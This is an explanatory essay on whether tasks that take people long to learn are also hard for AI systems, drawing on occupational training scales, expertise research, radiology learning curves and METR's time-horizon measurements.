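# Human training time and how hard tasks are for AI systems

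## The question and the terms it needs

Human training time is the amount of schooling, practice and experience a person typically needs to do a task competently. It ranges from a minute or two for some tasks to more than a decade for others. People often use it as a rough guide to how demanding a kind of work is. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems also master the quick skills first and the slow ones last is an empirical question, though it is natural to expect that they do.

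To write a good legal memo, a person has to find the court decisions that bear on a client's problem, notice which of them later courts have undercut, and judge what a court would probably do now. In the United States, that person normally holds a law degree. Degrees of that class usually take at least six years of full-time study, including college, according to *Professional Occupations Education and Training Categories* (2009), an appendix to federal guidance on wages. Nearly anyone can fold a shirt after watching it done once. Yet a chatbot can draft the memo in about a minute, though the draft may be good or bad, while robots had trouble folding laundry for years. Several companies worked on the problem and mostly ended up with machines too slow or too sloppy to be useful, according to DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026).

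It is still reasonable to expect the memo to be harder. Lawyers presumably gain some ability from six years of study, and a machine has to acquire that ability too. But much of what lawyers study is text, and a machine can process far more text than any lawyer could read. And the person who learns to fold a shirt in a minute already has hands, eyes and a childhood's experience of handling cloth, which the one-minute training time doesn't include.

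### Training time and working time

Training time is easy to confuse with working time, which is how long a trained person needs to complete the task once. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety research podcast AXRP, gave an example in the episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving an easy differential equation each take about a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but a great many people can do the multiplication, while the equation requires a calculus course. A task can also take hours and need almost no training, such as washing up after a wedding.

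Filan's guest, David Rein, is a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long people take on the tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR has people with relevant expertise attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Rein said that METR wants to "factor out" the expertise. This is sensible because ordinary benchmarks already grade questions by how few people can answer them, and models that could solve Olympiad mathematics in 2025 still had trouble with fairly simple errands. But it means that the time horizon is designed to exclude training time. Filan mentioned years of education as another measure of difficulty that METR might have used, and Rein said that METR had tried some alternatives but by no means all.

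### Three senses of "hard for AI"

AI difficulty can mean a given model's failure rate on a task, the data and computation needed to reach some level of performance, or the date when an AI system first reached that level. People switch between these senses, usually without harm, but how difficult shirt folding is for AI depends on which sense they use.

Folding a shirt is now easy for the best systems when difficulty is measured by failure rate. The robotics company Sunday tested its robot in homes that were new to it and reported the results in *ACT-2 Preview* (2026). The robot successfully folded T-shirts in 99.0% of 312 attempts, and garments of all kinds in 99.1% of 785.

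In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of one robot model on different amounts of recorded robot work, then gave each version the same extra examples of shirt folding. In every trial the robot had to take a crumpled shirt from a basket, spread it out and fold it within five minutes.

| Recorded robot work used in pretraining | Successful folds |
|---|---|
| 500 hours | 55% |
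| 2,500 hours | 70% |
| 5,000 hours | 100% |

With only 20 trials per version, the last figure is less certain than it looks. A robot that fails 14% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect run. The trend is clear enough, though. Five thousand hours is two and a half years of full-time work, and a person learns the same task from one demonstration.

Even that comparison depends on whether one counts earlier learning. Sunday took four copies of its pretrained model and showed each copy a single demonstration of a new folding technique. Each copy then carried out its technique on a garment that had not been part of this extra training. Without any pretraining, the same company's robot succeeded 96% of the time in the settings where it had practiced and 14% of the time in new ones. So the data needed for a new fold is one example if pretraining is excluded and a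 very large collection if it is included. The same ambiguity applies to the human who needs "one demonstration".

A third way to order tasks is by the date when machines became able to do them. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s, as Erdil notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Laundry came later still. It was a contest problem at a robotics conference in 2026, where 62 teams entered the simulation round that Larchenko describes in *Learning to Fold* (2026). The date also depends on the level of performance required. The French startup Gobano ran a towel-folding robot for an 18-hour shift with 99.5% success, DeGeurin reports, but at 68% of a human worker's pace. On that evidence, robots can fold towels reliably but not yet at human speed.

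The shirt task is therefore easy for AI if judged by how often the best robots failed at it in 2026, but hard if judged by how much data they needed, and AI mastered it late. The claim that tasks people take longer to learn are also harder for AI could be true by one of these measures and false by another.

### How people measure training time

Years of schooling are the simplest measure, but they miss whatever a person learns afterward. An accountant needs four years of college and then several years of accounting work to count as qualified, according to O*NET OnLine's *Job Zones*, a guide to the US government's current database of occupations. Counting years of experience captures this later learning, but it also includes years in which a person learned little.

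The US Labor Department built a scale that combines the two. Specific vocational preparation, or SVP, is the time a typical worker needs to learn the techniques, information and facility for "average performance" in a particular job. The US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1991) divides it into nine levels:

| SVP level | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 | Short demonstration only |
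| 2 | More than a short demonstration, up to 1 month |
| 3 | Over 1 month, up to 3 months |
| 4 | Over 3 months, up to 6 months |
| 5 | Over 6 months, up to 1 year |
| 6 | Over 1 year, up to 2 years |
| 7 | Over 2 years, up to 4 years |
| 8 | Over 4 years, up to 10 years |
| 9 | Over 10 years |

Apprenticeships, vocational courses, training on the job and necessary experience in other jobs all count toward SVP, as does the part of college that aims at a particular occupation. General schooling is excluded and has a separate scale, which in mathematics runs from adding two-digit numbers to advanced calculus. SVP therefore assumes someone who can already read, count and use their hands. It also measures calendar time, so a two-year apprenticeship counts as two years however much practice it contained. From level 2 up, each level's upper limit is two to three times the one below it, so moving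 up one level roughly doubles the time.

The department last updated the dictionary in 1991 and has since replaced it with a database, O*NET, which sorts occupations into broader "job zones". According to *Procedures for O*NET Job Zone Assignment* (Rivkin and Craven, 2021), O*NET originally assigned zones by averaging SVP levels. It now surveys workers or experts about the schooling, related experience and on-the-job training that an occupation needs. Two analysts separately use the answers to assign a zone, and a senior analyst settles disagreements. Schooling is the main criterion, but a requirement for long experience can raise the zone, mostly for occupations that need little schooling.

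O*NET had five job zones until February 2026, when it merged the bottom two (O*NET, *What's New?*, 2026). Rivkin and Gregory (2025) explain in *O*NET Job Zones in Transition* that occupations needing almost no preparation had become scarce. O*NET's *Job Zones* file now rates 923 occupations.

| Job zone | Usual preparation | SVP range | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | High school or less; up to a year of training on the job | Below 6 | Dishwashers, security guards |
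| 3 | Vocational school, an associate's degree or related experience | 6 to below 7 | Electricians, barbers |
| 4 | Usually a bachelor's degree, plus several years of experience or training | 7 to below 8 | Graphic designers, cost estimators |
| 5 | Usually graduate school; often more than five years of experience | 8 and above | Lawyers, astronomers, veterinarians |

Because schooling carries the most weight, a job zone is not quite a measure of time. O*NET OnLine puts electricians in zone 3 and lists their training as three or four years of apprenticeship or several years of vocational training. Three or four years is level 7 on the SVP scale, but the range for zone 3 ends below 7. The ratings also depend on judgment. O*NET moved computer systems analysts from zone 3 to zone 4 after reviewing the underlying data, according to its *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*.

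The more serious limitation for comparisons with AI is that zones describe whole occupations. Lawyers are in zone 5, so a researcher who gives every task the zone of its occupation will label some of lawyers' very easy tasks, such as scheduling meetings, as needing graduate school. These labels make any relation between training time and AI difficulty harder to see.

### How a language model learns

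Most of the evidence about long-trained skills concerns language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their training starts with pretraining, for which developers collect an enormous amount of text, including web pages, books and computer code, and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a neural network, essentially a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | the tokens before it) over the whole collection. Developers don't label passages by how long people had to train to write them. The model learns grammar and facts this way, and also a good deal of skill, because being able to follow a proof makes its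 next line easier to predict.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. A score might come from the known answer to a mathematics problem, from tests that a program has to pass, or from a rating by a person or another model. Developers often add a shorter stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers. An important difference from pretraining is that the model produces the attempts itself, so it can find steps that no person has written down.

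The last ingredient is how a model is used after training. Before it answers, a current model writes out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, and can work through a problem at length. As an agent, it also runs programs or searches, reads the results and continues. In the METR tests that Rein described to AXRP in September 2025, a model could use about 8 million tokens on a single task. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fails completely as an agent, but Rein suggested that for a very simple multiple-choice task, one can just compare the probabilities it gives to the options.

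Folding robots learn in a broadly similar way. Su and colleagues started with a model pretrained on images and text and trained it on the recorded robot work. They then ran the robot on real laundry, had a person take over whenever it had trouble, and trained it further on those corrections. Their recordings contain the movements that produced each fold, whereas a legal memo in a text collection usually doesn't include the false starts that came before it.

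### Three possible answers

Tasks that take people longer to train for may also be harder for AI. On this view, longer training reflects how much there is to learn, and an AI system that sees mainly finished work misses much of it. If so, ranking a varied set of tasks by training time and by AI difficulty would give a clearly positive rank correlation, which is a measure from −1 to 1 of how closely two rankings match.

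Human training time could also correlate negatively with difficulty for AI systems. People may learn to see and grasp quickly because evolution has prepared them for it, and need years to learn things like algebra because it hasn't. Machines lack that preparation for seeing and grasping, but they have a large amount of written algebra to learn from. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning has been easier to build into machines than perception and movement.

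Or training time may add little to our predictions once we know other things about a task, such as how much data exists, whether a machine can check the result, and whether the work requires dexterity. A correlation in the raw rankings would then shrink toward zero among tasks that are alike in those respects. Erdil comes close to this position. He writes that difficulty for humans "at best weakly correlates" with difficulty for AI, though he rejects the idea that the two are unrelated, because he thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles. To predict which tasks AI will take over early, he looks for a wide performance gap between the average person and the best people, given equal training time. His forecasts do not follow the job zones. He expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematical research early, and he grouped surgeons, who train for about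 a decade, with plumbers and car mechanics among the jobs it would take over late.

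## What the years of human training consist of

Surgeons and chess grandmasters both train for about a decade, but future surgeons attend lectures, work on hospital wards and wait for the next round of admissions, while future grandmasters mostly play and study chess. A figure like "ten years" therefore combines several kinds of time: reading what others have written down, learning prerequisites in order, practicing until a skill is fluent, waiting for feedback, picking up know-how from colleagues, and getting through terms, quotas and licensing rules. Each of these is slow for people for different reasons, and AI systems share only some of those limits.

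### Reading and prerequisites

Someone who reads 250 words a minute for four hours a day, 300 days a year, gets through 18 million words a year. Developers pretrain language models on trillions of tokens, so reading speed, which limits every student, hardly limits a model. Students also forget much of what they read and have to review it. Models are bad at retaining rarely mentioned facts too, but they can often look them up in seconds.

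Some knowledge is useless to a student who lacks what comes before it. Scott Young, who blogs about learning, gives the example of quantum physics. Students climb from arithmetic through algebra and calculus to differential equations, which usually takes years, and many drop out on the way. The time that such a subject takes is

*T* = *t*₀ + *t*₁ + *t*₂ + …

where *t*₀ is the time for the subject itself and the other terms are the times for the prerequisites that the learner still lacks. Suppose that arithmetic takes 1,000 hours, algebra 300, calculus 200, differential equations 100 and a first course in quantum physics 150. (The numbers are made up.) A child starting from nothing is 1,750 hours away from finishing the course, while a student who knows the mathematics is 150 hours away. The course itself takes half as long as algebra did.

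Every physicist, accountant and engineer has to learn arithmetic separately, and their training times all include it. A model may also need arithmetic before it can learn calculus, but its developers only have to train that skill once, because every copy of the model will have it.

### Practice until a skill is fluent

Young thinks he could teach almost anyone the rules of chess in half an hour, so nearly all of a chess player's training is practice. Chase and Simon (1973) studied what that practice produces in *Perception in Chess*. They showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a chess position for five seconds, then had them rebuild it from memory. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. The master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared,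 and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

So the master didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon's explanation is that short-term memory holds only about five items, but for a master each item can be a "chunk", a familiar group of four or five pieces. They tested just one person at each level, though their results agreed with earlier work by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot. He had also found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones.

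*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports Chase and Simon's estimate that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 of these patterns. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (Chang and Lane, 2018) reports their estimate of the practice needed, 10,000 to 50,000 hours. At the low end of both ranges, that is one new pattern every 12 minutes of practice. Chase and Simon also thought that nobody had become a grandmaster in less than about ten years, a claim that grew into a "ten-year rule" for expertise in general.

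The rule has exceptions. Faustino Oro, an Argentine boy, learned chess in May 2020 and completed the requirements for the grandmaster title in 2026, according to FIDE's *Faustino Oro, the 'Messi of chess,' becomes second-youngest GM in history* (2026). Part of the ten years also reflects how long people can concentrate, because 10,000 hours at three hours a day takes about nine years. A chess program doesn't need those nine years, even though it may need far more games than a person does, because it doesn't sleep and can play thousands of games at once.

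Practice also has diminishing returns. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a "power law of practice", which seemed to fit tasks as different as making cigars and reading upside-down text. In its simplest form, the time a person takes on the *N*th attempt is

*T*(*N*) = *T*(1) × *N*^(−*α*)

where *α* describes how fast the person improves. If the first attempt takes an hour and *α* is 1/3, the eighth takes 30 minutes, the 64th takes 15 and the 512th takes seven and a half. Each halving requires eight times as much total practice as the one before. The next halving would take another 3,584 attempts, which helps to explain why people can become passable at something in months and still be getting faster years later.

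The curve is less reliable as a forecast, because people sometimes find a better method and stop following the old curve. In *Learning curves in radiological reporting of whole-body MRI in plasma cell disease*, three trainees halved their reading times over 26 patients but still needed about 31 minutes per patient, against 4.5 for an experienced radiologist. If they had kept following the power law, they would have needed more than 200,000 patients to catch up. In a second session, however, the most senior trainee matched the radiologist's pace eight times, and the other two did so twice each.

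Anderson (1982) thought that any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours to learn reasonably well. On his account, learners start by applying facts and instructions one at a time. With practice, sequences of steps merge into single steps that have the facts built in. Much of the benefit is speed, which an AI system can get from better hardware instead.

### How much practice explains

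The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that the kind of practice matters. In 1993 he and his colleagues defined deliberate practice as structured activity done explicitly to improve performance, rather than for money or fun. They asked violinists how many hours they had practiced alone. By age 20, the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours, a good group about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. The researchers concluded that practice could largely account for differences in the skill people eventually reach.

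Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, tested this claim by combining 88 studies. They calculated how much of the variance in performance, a measure of how widely people differ, goes along with differences in accumulated practice. This share is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.42 gives 18%. The same researchers later gave slightly corrected figures in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020):

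| Field | Variance that practice explained |
|---|---|
| Games | 24% |
| Music | 23% |
| Sports | 20% |
| Education | 5% |
| Professions | 1% |
| All fields | 14% |

The table's 1% figure for professions is the share of the differences between professionals that practice explains, not the share of a professional's skill that comes from practice. If all radiologists had read the same number of scans, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though none of them could have done the job untrained. Hambrick and colleagues are careful to make this distinction. They cite a student who could repeat seven digits from memory at first and 79 after more than 200 hours of training. The figure for professions might also be low because it is hard to measure how good a professional is.

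Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, objected that the 2014 analysis had used too loose a definition. In the studies that met their own criteria, practice explained more than 50% of the variance after a correction for measurement error, according to Ericsson's later reply, *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*. Hambrick and colleagues answer that Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several he had previously cited in support of his view. They also found him inconsistent about whether a teacher has to design the practice. Their complaint seems fair, but a stricter definition could still be the better one. Under either definition, a lot of the variation remains unexplained.

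Training times for the same skill vary widely, so comparing AI with a "typical" human training time can be misleading. Hambrick and colleagues describe a survey of 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires. Those who became masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice before reaching that level. Misremembering probably doesn't explain all of this nearly eightfold difference.

Counting only the hours spent in one field can also leave out relevant learning in others. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on world-class performers. According to RPTU's summary of the review, *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, these performers had practiced more in other disciplines and progressed more slowly early on than people just below their level.

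### Feedback that is rare, late or misleading

Practice teaches people little if they never find out whether they were right. Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein for studying skilled firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

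Fire commanders do fairly well on both counts. Stock traders don't, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein also describe an early 20th-century physician whose hunches about which patients would get typhoid kept coming true. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he was infecting them himself.

Long training therefore doesn't guarantee much skill. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges and psychiatrists. Physicians, nurses and auditors were good at some of their tasks and bad at others.

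AI systems can't learn from valid cues where none exist either, but where the cues are only weak, machines have an advantage over people because they apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein report on 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with statistical formulas or other mechanical rules. The rules did better in about half the studies and the experts in only eight.

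Good feedback can shorten human training a great deal. In *Prostate MRI learning curves* (2025), Stegarescu, Burian and colleagues gave 14 trainees 200 prostate scans to interpret and told them after each one whether they agreed with the experts. Ten were radiology trainees with a median of 2.7 years of experience, and four were urology trainees with no imaging experience. None had read prostate MRI before. Both groups stopped improving after roughly 70 to 75 scans. On the main question, whether a scan showed a suspicious lesion and where, the urology trainees ended up agreeing with the experts 81% of the time and the radiology trainees 77%, a difference well within the margin of error. Both groups agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

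More years of radiology training made no clear difference to this score, but the study had so few trainees that it could have missed a modest effect. It covered one narrow task, and everyone in it was already a physician. Still, the trainees had eight weeks for the whole exercise. The number of cases is not unusual, since most readers in *Inter-reader agreement in multimodality imaging of carotid plaque-RADS* reached basic proficiency at scoring scans of neck arteries after 100 to 150 cases.

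Residents rarely get cases so conveniently in ordinary hospital work. In the second half of 2018 and of 2019, about 33 residents at one US program interpreted around 44,500 imaging studies per half-year, according to *Evidence for an adverse impact of remote readouts on radiology resident productivity*. That is roughly 2,700 a year for each resident. At that pace, a resident would need more than 27 years to see 75 examples of a condition that appears in one study out of a thousand.

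*A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* recommends digital libraries of cases with verified diagnoses for this reason. Such a library helps an AI system even more, because the system can go through several careers' worth of cases. But neither people nor AI systems can observe a new drug's effects after five years until five years have passed.

### Colleagues and institutions

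Some of what trainees need to know is not in any book. Kahneman and Klein mention nurses who recognized infections in newborns before blood tests detected them but couldn't at first explain how. Trainees pick up this knowledge by working next to people who have it, which they can do in only one hospital at a time. A language model isn't in the hospital, so it depends on somebody recording what happens there.

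The study of residents gives some indirect evidence that being in the same room matters. In 2020, some radiology divisions moved entirely to remote readouts, the sessions in which a supervisor goes over cases with a resident. Residents in those divisions interpreted 30% fewer imaging studies, while the number hardly changed in divisions that kept some readouts in person. The pandemic may have affected the divisions differently in other ways, and the study measured residents' output rather than how much they learned.

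Institutions also add to the time human training takes. Specialist societies set the number of prostate scans a reader must complete for certification, but Stegarescu and colleagues point out that they do so mostly by consensus, without learning curves to support the number. *Medical workforce in the United States* counted about 60 integrated residency programs in interventional radiology, with just over 120 positions in total. Because places are limited, a qualified applicant who misses out has to wait for another round. None of this slows a model's training, although regulators and hospitals may take years to let the model do the work.

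### Thirteen years of a radiologist's training

A US radiologist typically spends four years in college, four in medical school, one in general clinical work and four in a radiology residency, for a total of 13. Many add a fellowship. Nobody seems to have measured how this time divides among kinds of learning, so the split below is a rough guess. It treats half of college as an admission requirement that has little to do with radiology, and most of the clinical time before residency as learning from colleagues and patients.

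| Part of the training | Years | Main human limit | Could an AI system shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and lectures | 2.5 | Reading speed and memory | Yes, nearly all of it |
| Prerequisites | 1.5 | Everyone starts from nothing | Yes; copies inherit them |
| Practice until fluent | 2.5 | Sleep, and one scan at a time | Yes in years, though perhaps not in number of scans |
| Rare or delayed feedback | 1.5 | Too few cases in one career | Only where verified past cases exist |
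| Know-how from colleagues and patients | 2.5 | One body in one hospital | Only where somebody has recorded it |
| Terms, admissions and fixed program lengths | 2.5 | Rules | Yes for training, but not for permission to practice |

On this guess, an AI system could compress about nine of the 13 years, while the other four depend on what hospitals have kept. Someone else might reasonably move a year or two between rows. Treating all 13 years as a measure of how hard it is to read a scan would be harder to defend, because urology trainees learned in eight weeks to read one kind of scan about as well as the radiology trainees did.

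### Whether long training means a complex skill

One objection to this account is that people train for years because some skills are complex, and a complex skill should be hard for any learner. This is partly right. As Young notes, anyone can learn to play perfect tic-tac-toe in minutes, and no amount of competition could make that take ten years, because long practice is only worthwhile if a skill leaves room for improvement.

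Quantum physics and chess take a long time to learn for different reasons. Young calls quantum physics intrinsically difficult because it has so many prerequisites. Chess has almost none, and he attributes its long training mainly to competition, since players have to beat others who have also practiced for years. He suggests that if hardly anyone played Go, a few hundred hours of practice might be enough to become world champion.

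His account of chess is convincing, but "intrinsic" seems like the wrong word for physics. A long chain of prerequisites doesn't show that any one step is difficult. In the made-up example above, the physics course was one of the shorter steps, and most of the 1,750 hours went into mathematics that an engineer would have needed anyway. A model that has already learned the mathematics has only the last step left to learn.

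Chess and Go are a better test because both require very long practice but few prerequisites. One of Young's readers told him that many competitive Go players put in more than 30,000 hours, and chess grandmasters can also spend tens of thousands. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but no program beat a top Go professional in a full match without a handicap until 2016. The hours people put into the two games would not have predicted this gap of almost 20 years. Chess programs could rely largely on searching through possible moves. Go has a larger board and far more moves to consider, so programs also needed a way to recognize promising positions.

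## Training time, working time and human failure rates

Training time would have been a poor guide to when computers would master chess and Go. Researchers who want to predict what AI can do usually measure human difficulty in other ways: by how long a trained person needs to do a task once, or by how many people get it wrong. The three measures tend to go together, which is why people often treat them as one, but they also come apart. Training time and working time are the easiest to separate:

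| | Short working time | Long working time |
|---|---|---|
| Short training | Folding a shirt; telling which of four file names is a script | Planning a week's trip for ten people |
| Long training | Solving an easy differential equation; deciding whether a scan shows a tumor | Drafting a legal memo; rewriting a trading program to run 30 times faster |

A task's training time and working time don't determine how many people fail at it. Almost everyone can fold a shirt, but native Dutch speakers failed at about half of a set of word puzzles that need no training beyond knowing the language. The failure rate also depends on who is trying. Most randomly chosen adults will fail to solve a differential equation because they never took the course, while the few mathematics students who fail will mostly have made slips. A high failure rate can therefore come from missing training, a confusing question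 or carelessness.

### How METR measures working time

METR's time horizon uses only working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program checks the answers. Finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes people about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and the trading program task in the grid takes eight hours.

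To time the tasks, METR recruits testers, mainly through its staff's professional networks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), testers need a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and must pass a qualification task in their field. They have about five years of experience on average. These requirements ensure that testers are trained, but METR doesn't record how much of that training each task requires.

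The testers generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps a single slow tester from dominating the result. If one tester needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the two and a half hours an ordinary average would give.

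METR leaves out the failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, of which only 286 succeeded. Rein acknowledged on AXRP that a failure by a qualified person is evidence that a task is hard, but he thought METR would need more attempts per task to make good use of it. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives the further reason that many of the failures had causes that don't apply to models.

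Leaving out failed human attempts affects METR's time horizons more than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with those attempts included. The horizons rose by 28–47%, because counting failures increases the measured length of tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%.

Models then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In the formula that Kwa and colleagues use, the probability of success depends on the difference between the logarithms of the model's horizon *h* and the task's working time *t*. It can be rearranged as

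*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and *P* is 50% whatever the slope, which is what makes *h* the 50% horizon. Setting *β* to 1 for simplicity leaves *P* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*). A model with a two-hour horizon would then do as follows:

| Working time *t* | *t*/*h* | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
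| 7.5 minutes | 1/16 | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 1/4 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 20% |
| 32 hours | 16 | 6% |

The simplified slope is fairly realistic. With the average slope that METR reports for its software tasks, the model would succeed at 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour ones.

The formula does not include years of training, so it gives two tasks with the same working time the same predicted success, even if people can learn one in a day and need ten years to learn the other.

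The prediction is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So which two-hour tasks a model can do depends largely on something other than working time, possibly training time.

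### Filan and Rein on expertise

On AXRP, Filan worried that METR's method assigns similar times to tasks of very different difficulty. His example was multiplying 67 by 34 and solving a differential equation. METR times only people who can do a task, so the two times are about equal, but Filan thought the equation was still harder in some sense. He also suggested how METR might reply, which is that perhaps the equation only requires more background knowledge, and AI systems can simply learn that.

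Rein agreed that difficulty for people was important to measure. He had worked on GPQA, a benchmark that did so with science questions at roughly PhD level, which models had nearly mastered by the time of the interview. The time horizon was meant to measure something else. He hoped that factoring out expertise would leave something closer to the number of actions a task requires, and perhaps to agency more broadly. He called this speculative and said that the number of actions would be hard to determine.

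Suppose that 90% of adults can do the multiplication and 5% can solve the equation, each in two minutes. METR would count both as two-minute tasks. For a benchmark of everyday computer use, however, METR corrected for human failures by dividing the working times by the 72% success rate. The same correction would make the multiplication a 2.2-minute task and the equation a 40-minute one. An employer could learn something about how scarce the skill is from the 40-minute figure, but two minutes is probably the better number for predicting whether a model that has read hundreds of calculus textbooks can solve the equation.

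Rein has the stronger argument, at least for finding out whether training time matters, because a measure that combined training with working time could not show which of the two makes tasks hard for AI. He also pointed out that we would learn little about a kind of work by timing random people who never do it.

But METR hasn't fully factored out training time, because training also changes working time. Rein gave the example of a short data-processing script, which might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a more junior one 15 to 30. Kwa and colleagues found a larger gap when they timed fixes to METR's own software, with contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The same fix can therefore count as a ten-minute task or a two-hour task,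 depending on how well the tester knows the code.

The longer tasks in METR's set probably also tend to require more training. A beginner can learn in a minute which file name belongs to a script, whereas speeding up the trading program requires knowing how to write code for graphics chips. Rein said that another long task, attacking a modified version of an old cryptographic algorithm, demands expertise more than a large number of steps. If longer tasks do generally require more training, some of the apparent effect of working time could be an effect of training. Rating every task for the training it needs would help settle this.

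A related bias would work in the opposite direction if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger testers, because those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler thinks this could change the doubling time and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

### How well working time predicts success

Working time predicts AI success well on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues averaged success rates across all the models they tested and found that the logarithm of working time accounted for about 80% of the variation. However, the tasks range from seconds to many hours, and such a wide range makes a strong relationship easier to find.

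Within a narrower range of working times, longer tasks can be almost no harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, then compared it with the task's working time without assuming a linear relationship. Between two and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly increased with working time. Below and above that range, it rose steadily. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

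The data are weakest for the longest tasks. METR reports that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its expanded set that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. An expert estimating a task's length may well guess higher if the task requires rare knowledge. If so, training time would affect the time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, though they improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks. People probably learn to cope with unclear and changing conditions during long training, so the ratings may capture some of the effect of training, even though no one measured it.

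Ordinary work is messier than most of METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam converted scores from a different index instead of using METR's own measurements, but the conversion alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

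### Differences between fields

One reason to expect working time to matter is that long tasks often have many steps, each of which has to go right. A model that gets 99% of steps right will complete ten in a row 90% of the time, but 100 in a row only 37% of the time. This effect doesn't depend on how long the steps take to learn. It suggests that working time should predict less in fields where longer tasks don't have more such steps.

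METR found some support for this when it estimated horizons on other benchmarks in 2025. Success depended strongly on working time for competitive programming problems, but video length hardly mattered for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspected that a question about a long video takes about as many steps as one about a short video. But the length of a video isn't the time a person needs to answer, so this is only indirect evidence about working time.

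METR also looked at freelance programming jobs, where a job's price presumably reflects both the hours it takes and the scarcity of the skill. OpenAI's o1 model did not do statistically significantly better on cheap jobs than on expensive ones. This surprised METR, and it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that scarce human skills are hard for AI.

The horizons themselves differed even more between fields. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen or a web browser. Horizons in most fields doubled every two to six months, but the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured by a different method, took about 20 months to double. Models have improved a lot since then, so the differences between fields are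 now more informative than the absolute numbers.

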